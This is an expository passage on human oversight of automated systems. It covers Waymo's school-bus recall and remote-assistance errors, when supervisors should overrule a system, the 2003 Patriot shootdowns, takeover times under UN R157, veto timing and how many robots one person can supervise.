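Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault involving school buses. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

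Police and school districts noticed the problem, and so did Waymo's engineers, who identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. The company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation, described in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after a media report that a car had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta, near students who were getting off.

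Waymo's recall report describes a decision by the software and does not mention any request for help, so that fault and the Austin error call for different remedies. The correction programs a car to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. It would not obviously help if the software has accepted an assistant's answer that there is no such bus. Better-trained assistants can't prevent a violation if the software never sends them a question.

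Incidents continued after the correction. The Austin school district reported five more in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB is also examining one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports a further case on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the correction had been adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency identified came after Waymo had finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

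That finding is less damning than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, probably much less time than the period afterwards. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. But a citation depends on someone recording the violation, and Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

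Investigators have published a wrong answer from a remote assistant for only one of these incidents, the 12 January case. In the others, an assistant may also have answered wrongly, or the software may have made the mistake alone. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. When it opened the investigation in January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027.

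### Checking an answer the software needed

Every company told Markey that its software would reject unsafe advice, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The doubt is more justified when an assistant supplies a fact than when they suggest a path. The software can check a suggested path against its sensor readings and reject it if a cyclist is in the way. It has much less to check a fact against, because it sent the question when its own readings had not settled the matter.

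Whatever the assistant said about the bus, the car can still detect a child in the road and brake. Waymo similarly says that collision avoidance kept working in its recalled cars as they drove past buses. But the sensors may detect a child too late if she runs out from behind a bus, and the law requires drivers to stop before anyone appears.

The software can also treat the answer as evidence that might be wrong. Suppose it estimates an 80 per cent chance that the signals are active, which is odds of 4 to 1, and suppose assistants are right 99 times in 100. A "No" divides those odds by 99, leaving 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4 per cent. If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, then under the threshold rule the car should wait whenever the probability is above about 1 per cent. It should therefore wait despite the "No". If the software had started at 30 per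 cent, the same answer would lower the probability to about 0.4 per cent, and the car could go.

This calculation assumes that the assistant's errors are unrelated to whatever made the software uncertain. If low sun has washed out the image, both may misread it, and the assistant's answer is less reliable than the calculation implies. The NTSB has not said how Waymo's software in Austin combined the assistant's answer with its own estimate.

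Designers could also treat the two answers differently. A "Yes" keeps the car still and risks only a short delay, so the software can accept it at once. A "No" lets the car pass what may be a bus full of children, so the software could require a second assistant to agree. The software could also ask separately about the vehicle, the lights and the stop arms, which would make a contradiction easier to spot, or it could wait for the suspected bus to move. Each of these measures would sometimes hold up traffic, and a second assistant who sees the same poor picture may make the same mistake.

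The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop running its cars while students are being picked up and dropped off, a remedy that did not depend on anyone reading a bus's signals correctly. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email of 24 November, an NHTSA official asked whether the company had done so or planned to. According to the district, Waymo refused.

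## When a supervisor should overrule the system

A supervisor who notices something odd still has to decide whether the system is wrong. Suppose a delivery robot turns away from a stretch of pavement that looks clear on her screen. Its sensors may have detected an open manhole that her video doesn't show, or its software may have mistaken a shadow for one. Sending the robot on would save the delivery if the pavement is clear, but the robot could fall into the manhole if there is one.

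### Trust in the right cases

A supervisor can over-rely on a system by accepting what it does when it is wrong or working beyond its abilities, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it would have done the job properly. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

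Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because a person can have one without the other. A supervisor may trust a robot's route planner but still steer by hand because the planner takes too long to start. Lee and See want trust to be calibrated, which means it matches what the system can do. They also want it to have resolution, which means it changes substantially when the system's capability does, and specificity, which means it applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole machine.

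A supervisor's trust in a system is of little use if it is right only on average. Suppose a robot proposes 100 routes, of which 90 are sound, and two supervisors each accept 90. Both seem to trust the robot exactly as much as they should. But one rejects the 10 bad routes and makes no mistakes, while the other accepts all 10 bad routes and rejects 10 good ones, making 20 mistakes, twice as many as the robot would have made alone.

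General attitudes to automation can be misleading too. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4 per cent of a steadily reliable system's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest, only as an idea to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. A company that used such a questionnaire to hire sceptics might end up with worse supervisors.

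### What overruling does to the error rate

Suppose a system errs in 2 per cent of cases, and its supervisor corrects 70 per cent of those errors but wrongly overrules 5 per cent of the correct outputs. Over 1,000 outputs, she corrects 14 errors and introduces 49, raising the total from 20 to 55.

| | Errors among the 20 wrong outputs | Errors among the 980 correct outputs | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
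| System alone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| System with supervisor | 6 | 49 | 55 |

The supervisor corrects 14 errors but introduces 49, which raises the error rate from 2 per cent to 5.5 per cent. This happens because the system produces 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so she has far more chances to introduce an error than to fix one.

To find the break-even point, let e be the system's error rate, c the share of errors she corrects, and f the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrules. The error rate with her involved is

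e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

which is lower than e only if

f < ec / (1 − e).

Suppose the system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases (e) and the supervisor catches 70 per cent of those errors (c). Her interventions prevent more errors than they cause only if she overrules less than 0.014/0.98, or about 1.4 per cent, of the system's correct decisions (f). This means more than half of her interventions have to be right. In the example, 14 of her 63 interventions are right, or 22 per cent.

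As a system improves, a supervisor has to wrongly overrule fewer of its correct outputs to reduce errors overall. If she corrects 70 per cent of the system's errors and its error rate is 10 per cent, she can wrongly overrule up to about 7.8 per cent of correct outputs and still reduce the total. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, she can wrongly overrule only about one correct output in 1,400. If she wrongly overrules 5 per cent of correct outputs, she helps only when the system errs more than about 6.7 per cent of the time. A software update that takes the error rate below that level could therefore cause her to add more errors than she removes, even if she works exactly as before.

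The example assumes that she reviews every output, that overruling a wrong output always fixes it, and that overruling a correct one always produces an error. It also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which is often false. Since she removes 14 mistakes but adds 49, her involvement is worthwhile if an uncorrected error is more than 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful override. For a single decision, she can use the threshold rule that engineers use for alarms. If an uncorrected error is nine times as bad as a wrongful override, she should overrule whenever she thinks the system is at least 10 per cent likely to be wrong.

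She could also do better by reviewing fewer outputs. Suppose 15 of the 20 errors fall among 100 outputs to which the system assigns low confidence. If she reviews only those 100, and corrects and introduces errors at the same rates as before, she corrects 10 or 11 and introduces about four. The total falls from 20 to about 14 because she now intervenes where errors are common enough to make it worthwhile, even though she is no better at judging any single case.

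### What the experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two on many tasks. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the experiments are a reasonable test of overruling.

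On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. This loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

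One experiment they discuss shows this pattern well because it used the same design for different tasks. Participants saw a case and the AI's prediction, and sometimes also a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of case.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

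The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, but people improved on its answers only when classifying birds. They cut the error rate from 27 per cent to 10, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. With the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. This hypothesis is plausible, since someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding that the AI is wrong, but they did not test it.

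Across the 2024 collection, experiments that displayed the system's confidence did not produce significantly better combinations than those that didn't, although seeing it should help people pick the right cases, as in the calculation above. The same was true of experiments that displayed explanations. This is weaker evidence than a trial that randomly assigns people to see the score, because the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants. Some displays may still work well, since a confidence score helps only if it is accurate and people act on it, and the average could hide those cases.

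*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 mostly newer papers. Combinations of people and AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on far fewer results. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

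In the newer analysis, unlike the 2024 one, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. It also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may be more promising than having one person second-guess a complete answer, although the researchers caution that these comparisons can't establish cause. Both analyses measure the quality of the final result, so neither separates missed errors from wrongful overrides. To know whether its supervisors help, a company would need their rates of both, which it could measure by having them review past cases with known answers.

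### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many governments allow officials to use an algorithm if a person can overrule it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies of this kind. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they all depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most of the evidence suggests people can't do so reliably.

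Supervisors can trust a system too much or overrule it too often. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes led people to trust it more even when it was wrong. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which increased detention. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

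Green argues that requiring human oversight is harmful if people can't do it well, because the requirement makes a flawed algorithm seem safe to adopt. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. If officials would have to overrule an algorithm often to make it acceptable, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

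Green also criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping, and the override calculation supports him. If a system errs in 2 per cent of cases and reviewers must disagree with it in 5 per cent, even a reviewer who catches every error must also overrule three correct outputs in every 100.

The judges are a less clear-cut example than the police officers because a judge who detains someone may be weighing considerations that the algorithm leaves out, whereas a facial recognition match is either right or wrong. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so it is also hard to show that a particular override was a mistake, though the racial disparity is harder to defend.

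There is also evidence that people can sometimes do what the rules expect. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The bird experiment is another example. People appear able to overrule a system well when they know the task and have useful information of their own, so a rule that only requires a person to be present does little to ensure good oversight.

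Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can fail easily and introduce its own errors, but they see this as a reason to specify and test it better. They distinguish three goals, each harder than the last: taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detecting and correcting its wrong outputs, and working with it so well that the person and system together outperform either alone. Green's evidence mostly concerns detecting wrong outputs, so it doesn't show that a person would be useless as a fallback when a system stops and signals that it needs help. However, Gaube and colleagues propose their framework without providing evidence that oversight designed this way would work.

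Green would accept human oversight that had evidence behind it, so he and his critics are closer than they first appear. It is harder to say what an agency should do while that evidence is missing. Green would keep the algorithm out of the decision, which seems right for sentencing or welfare, where a mistake can do serious damage and the person it harms may struggle to get it reversed. His approach is less convincing for a delivery robot, because a supervisor who stops it needlessly does little harm.

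### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had to decide whether to overrule the system, and a mistake either way could kill people. In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

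The Tornado was returning to a base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and so would have been heading for the battery itself. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had probably lost power, although FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it seemed to the aircrew to be working normally. The Patriot crew fired in what US Central Command later called "perceived self-defense", within their rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

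The crew had very little time to question the classification. A news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes a "split-second decision". Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the research behind Hawley's report, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". These are informal descriptions, but they suggest that a crew could do little more than check what was already on the screen. A missing identification signal would not have settled whether the classification was correct, since a real missile wouldn't have sent one either.

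After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human check before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

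The standby rule had in effect replaced the crews' veto with a requirement for their consent. But preparing the launchers also counted as consent, so an officer could authorise a shot without meaning to. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director on the grounds that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged the F/A-18.

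Considering base rates would have given the crews some reason for doubt. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition flights, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alarms, slightly more than the number of real missiles.

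General distrust would still have been a poor policy, because holding fire all 11 times would have spared two aircraft but let nine missiles through. Crews needed to trust the system more for some types of track than for others. Nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were correct, while the single engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. One case is weak evidence, and these figures leave out any false tracks at which crews chose not to fire. But earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, and Hawley found that this information never reached operator training.

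The Army had instead trained its crews to defer. Hawley writes that Patriot's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Investigators criticised the training for relying on rote drills rather than judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the officers' ability to keep track of other aircraft. The crews who fired were largely doing what the Army had taught them, so Hawley traces the over-reliance to designers, trainers and commanders as well as operators.

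The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would call for a largely automatic design. Hawley also warns that operators who trust the automation too little could be overwhelmed when many missiles arrive at once. He wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when to trust the system and when to check it.

The Air Force immediately responded to the loss of the F/A-18 by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Getting authorisation would often have taken too long against a ballistic missile, but no more missiles arrived. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But in 2017, Hawley reported that training was still too short and that similar errors continued to occur in operational tests,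 particularly when events did not follow the script.

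## How much time an intervention needs

A supervisor who rightly decides to overrule a system must still do so before the harm occurs. Patriot missile crews in 2003 had almost no time to question what their screens showed, while a warehouse manager who doubts an automatic order may have several hours. Before relying on a person to intervene, engineers can and should estimate whether she will have enough time.

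### Five stages and a deadline

To intervene, a person has to notice that something needs attention, understand what is happening, choose a response, act on it and regain stable control. A driver may hear a chime immediately but need two seconds to find the hazard. She may grab the wheel in time but then steer so sharply that the car skids, so an intervention isn't over when she first touches the controls.

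It can succeed only if

t_notice + t_understand + t_choose + t_act + t_stabilise + t_delay < t_available

where t_delay is any communication delay, such as the fraction of a second that robotaxi companies report for remote assistance. The available time runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any longer. For a car approaching an obstacle, that is the last moment at which full braking would still stop it, which comes some time before the collision.

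Suppose a car travelling at 70 mph, or 31.3 metres per second, warns its driver about a stationary vehicle ahead. If she takes 2.7 seconds to start braking, the car first covers about 84 metres. Braking at 1 g, roughly the best an ordinary car can do on a dry road, takes another 50 metres:

31.3 × 2.7 + 31.3² / (2 × 9.81) ≈ 84 + 50 = 134 metres

If the warning comes at exactly 134 metres and the driver takes one second longer, the car hits the vehicle at about 55 mph. If she takes five seconds, it hits at 70 mph before she touches the brake. These figures are optimistic because they assume she brakes as hard as possible from the first instant. At half that deceleration, braking alone takes 100 metres.

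A delay before alerting a distracted driver can use up time the driver needs to intervene. Ford's BlueCruise waited five seconds before alerting a driver who looked away, and a car travelling at 70 mph covers 156 metres in that time.

### What takeover experiments measured

The 2.7 seconds in the example is close to an average from driving research. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies in which people took back control from an automated car. Takeover time ran from the warning, or from the start of the hazard if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies provided 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants, and the mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds.

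Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the experiments set very different tasks. In one study, people who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. In the slowest study, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took almost 20 seconds. Across all the studies, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. A slow takeover can be sensible, because drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first.

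The table gives differences between conditions within the same study, which are better evidence of cause than comparisons between studies.

| What differed | Effect on the average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Second takeover rather than first | 1.00 second faster |
| Visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 seconds slower |
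| Sound or vibration rather than a visual warning alone | 1.41 seconds faster (few studies) |
| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert | 1.19 seconds slower (few studies) |

In a separate experiment, Zhang's group found that drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the warning. The researchers recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if they might need to take over urgently. They found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

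Drivers on real roads may well be slower than the 2.72-second average. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, which gave many of them practice, whereas an owner who rarely has to take over is closer to a first-time participant. The averages also exclude people who never responded. On the other hand, only five studies used a real car, and people may react less urgently in a simulator because nothing can hurt them.

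Crashes depend mostly on the slowest drivers, and an average gives little information about them. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't establish how much time is safe. Two earlier reviews they discuss suggested figures. One described less than seven seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other said that ten seconds seemed adequate but that this depends on the driver and the situation.

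### Control after the takeover

Takeover time alone does not show how safely a driver intervenes. A driver who grabs the wheel after 1.5 seconds and swerves into the path of a lorry is faster than one who takes four seconds, checks her mirror and brakes smoothly. In some experiments, drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A review of 11 studies found that drivers with more time took over later but controlled the car better.

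Newer studies therefore measure the quality of control as well as the speed of the response, for example by recording how close the car came to a collision or how sharply it braked and turned. But researchers have no standard set of measures, so their results are hard to combine into an average comparable to the 2.72 seconds. As a result, the last stage of an intervention is less well understood than the first four.

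Measuring takeover quality could also change which warnings engineers prefer. Warnings that indicate where the hazard is had almost no effect on average takeover time, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they might still help drivers understand the situation and respond better, which measuring time alone wouldn't show.

### The ten-second allowance in UN R157

Engineers can do little to make people respond faster, but they can make the car alert the driver sooner. To give the driver ten seconds before she must brake for an obstacle at 70 mph, the car has to identify it 363 metres ahead. A map can give that much notice of a motorway exit, but no sensor can give it for a load that has just fallen off the lorry in front, so the car must be able to handle such hazards by itself.

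*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) combines these two approaches. It sets approval requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which do all the driving within a motorway lane and correspond to SAE Level 3. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic.

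When the driver must take over, the system issues a transition demand, which combines a visual signal with sound or vibration. Any film or game on the car's own displays must stop at once. Within four seconds, the system must escalate the demand and include a warning that the driver can feel. If she still hasn't taken over, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop without her. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

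The system must keep driving during those ten seconds. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates, unlike the Ford cruise control that ignored such vehicles above 65 mph. If a collision becomes imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary without waiting for the driver. The ten seconds therefore mainly give the driver time to resume driving, rather than to prevent a crash that the car has failed to prevent.

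When an event is known in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Stopping at 4 metres per second squared, the maximum deceleration the manoeuvre should normally use, takes another 163 metres. The system must therefore issue the demand at least 524 metres before that point if the car holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins ten seconds later. For an unexpected event, the system only has to issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

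The system must also check that someone is available to respond. At least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, must have indicated an available driver within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the system gives a warning, followed within 15 seconds by a transition demand. If a driver fell asleep just after passing the check, the car could drive on for about 55 seconds before it began to stop. That delay may be acceptable in a car that handles hazards itself, but it would be intolerable in one that relied on its driver to spot them.

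Some of the rules concern how well the driver takes over. If she responds to a demand only by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that she is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road, before handing over. She can also override the system by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The system may then reduce its steering support gradually to help her get used to steering again. It must not switch automatically to a less capable feature that continues to steer or control speed, which might leave her unsure who was driving.

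A severe failure is the hardest case for this design. The system may begin stopping the car immediately, but the regulation allows for the possibility that the system can no longer meet all the requirements. The driver could then have to take over a damaged car with much less than ten seconds' notice.

### When stopping is dangerous

A minimum risk manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, where the risk is the lowest the vehicle can achieve in the circumstances but may still be high. If a car stops in a motorway lane, the drivers behind must notice that it is stationary and brake in time. The Honda in the San Antonio crash was stationary in such a lane when the Ford hit it.

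The United Nations regulation reduces this danger by allowing speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the manoeuvre. The system must choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most, which may be a hard shoulder, an emergency lane or the slowest lane of traffic. Gentle braking and hazard lights give following drivers more time to react. But if traffic blocks the way or a sensor has failed, the car may still have to stop where it is.

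A delivery robot whose software becomes uncertain halfway across a road would usually do better to finish crossing than to stop immediately. An aircraft can't stop at all, so its fallback has to keep it flying, and a missile battery that shuts down leaves whatever it was defending exposed. Engineers need to define where a system can safely stop as carefully as they define where it may operate. They also need to decide how far a faulty system may continue to reach a safer stopping place.

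This fallback matters even more in a driverless taxi, which has no driver to respond to a transition demand. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems in June 2026, and officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to monitor and report how their systems perform on the road. If their reports record where vehicles stopped and what happened next, they could provide some of the evidence on real stops that simulators can't.

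### Stopping, pausing, vetoing, adjusting and taking over

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions into six levels of mental effort, according to how much planning they require. He counts only temporary changes after which the system resumes its work, so he treats an emergency stop separately. The table applies his scheme to a supervisor's main choices.

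| Intervention | Herrmann's level | What the person has to work out | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Outside the scheme | Whether stopping is safer than continuing | Someone has to restart the system |
| Pause | 1 | When the system should resume | The system continues |
| Veto | 1 or 2 | Whether this particular action is wrong | The system waits, or the person changes the decision |
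| Take over | 2 | How to control the system from moment to moment | The person hands control back |
| Adjust | 3 or higher | Which setting to change, and what the change will do | The old setting returns |

At the higher levels, a person tries out a setting to see its effect, changes how the system will behave later, or manages side effects across several systems. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan actions and did not test them in experiments.

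The levels don't show which intervention is feasible in the time available. Taking over ranks below adjusting because a driver can do it from habit, but she may have only three seconds. In one of Herrmann's examples, a plant operator who doubts a warning about a failing pump raises the alarm threshold and checks the new value against past failures. This takes far more thought than steering, but the operator has time for it if the pump will probably last another day.

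People may also intervene sooner if pausing the system is easy. Herrmann argues that when restarting is slow and expensive, people avoid emergency stops and let a doubtful process run. In a related case, some lorry drivers switch off automatic braking because it can trigger needlessly when a car joins the motorway close in front of them, and they sometimes forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the braking for a set time and signals when it returns. Drivers would not have to remember to switch it back on, but the lorry would still lack automatic braking for a short time in busy traffic.

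### When a veto is only nominal

Suppose a delivery robot sends a message that it will leave the pavement, sets off, and reaches the road three seconds later. Its supervisor needs one second to notice the message, three to understand the situation, and one to decide and press "stop". The connection adds 0.3 seconds, so her command arrives 2.3 seconds after the robot has entered the road. Even if she is paying full attention, her working stop button gives her only a nominal veto because she can't make an informed decision in time.

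In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) describe meaningful human control as the ability to make informed choices in enough time to influence a system, and add that a person's decision must change the outcome. The robot's supervisor doesn't meet the first condition because she has too little time to understand the picture. A supervisor who understands it immediately could still fail to meet the second if the robot can't stop once its front wheels are over the kerb. The same problem arises when a software agent deletes a file before anyone has read the message announcing it.

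A very short veto window can still work if the person doesn't need to understand much. The participants who braked for a red stop sign in under a second had a single conspicuous signal and one correct response. But if a display can reliably signal when the supervisor should press the button, engineers could usually have the software stop the robot instead. Her judgement is most useful in ambiguous cases, which take longer to assess. If she presses "stop" whenever a message appears, without assessing the case, she will prevent some accidents but also block many sound decisions.

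A faster connection would save the robot's supervisor at most 0.3 of her 5.3 seconds. It would help more if the robot announced its plan while still 20 metres from the kerb, or waited on the pavement for ten seconds before carrying it out. The company could test either change by inserting unsafe plans into a simulator and counting how many supervisors stop the robot in time. It should base the waiting time on the slower supervisors rather than the average one. Where an action can't wait that long, people have to decide before the system sets off, by limiting what it may do.

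## How many systems one person can supervise

How many vehicles one person can supervise depends on how often they need her, how long each request takes, and how often several need her at once. A supervisor with enough time to help one robot may not have enough if another needs her at the same moment. Companies still want each person to cover many vehicles. The ratio of people to vehicles affects profit, as Koopman notes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. A robotaxi service that needed one person per car would save little by removing the driver.

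### The fan-out formula

The usual estimate starts with neglect time, which is how long a system performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to bring it back to an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses these times to estimate "fan-out", the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once.

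Suppose a delivery robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs one minute of help. Each cycle lasts 21 minutes and takes up one minute of the supervisor's time, so the robot needs 1/21 of her attention. In general, each robot needs a share of IT / (NT + IT), and the number of such shares in one person's working time is

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

If each robot can run unattended for 20 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can supervise 21 robots. While one robot runs unattended, the supervisor has time to help the other 20 for a minute each.

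The estimate depends only on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time, so a clearer screen can raise it as much as better driving software can. Halving the interaction time to 30 seconds raises the estimate to 41, and so does doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes.

A long neglect time is not always a good sign, though. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a person can neglect a slower robot for longer because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also gets less done. Neglect time also depends on the surroundings and the supervisor. If the same robot needs help every five minutes in a crowded city centre, the estimate falls from 21 to 6. A supervisor who distrusts the robot will step in before she has to.

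### What waiting does to the estimate

The figure of 21 assumes that each robot needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one, and that she works every minute of her shift. In practice, two robots sometimes need her together, and one of them has to wait. She may also fail to notice that a robot needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

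fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

The estimate drops from 21 to 11 if each robot in the example waits one minute for attention, and to 5 if each waits four minutes. Waiting has such a large effect because it is added to the interaction time, which was short to begin with.

A standard queueing calculation estimates the waits, assuming that the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages of 20 minutes and one minute. With 21 robots, a request would wait about 3.2 minutes on average for the supervisor, and three or four robots would be stopped at any moment. With 15 robots, the average wait would be about 1.4 minutes. Fifteen is also the most she could supervise without being busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies that found people perform significantly worse above that level.

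*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the largest useful team is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. This seems to contradict the previous point, but the two results measure different things. With 21 robots and random requests, the supervisor would still be idle about 13 per cent of the time, so a 22nd robot would get some extra work done, though all the robots would wait longer. That may be worthwhile if the robots are surveying an empty field, where a stopped robot harms nobody, but not if a stopped robot blocks a road.

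### An experiment with four drones

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, nine of whom had piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences and answered occasional questions from a commander. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, but participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, which it did 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other.

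Each of four displays was used by three participants. The simplest was a table of times and targets, and the second showed the table as a graphical timeline. The third added advice on how to spread out busy periods. With the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

| Why a drone waited | Average wait |
|---|---|
| The participant was working out and giving it new instructions | 81.5 seconds |
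| The participant was busy with another drone | 35.0 seconds |
| The participant had not noticed that it needed attention | 263.7 seconds |

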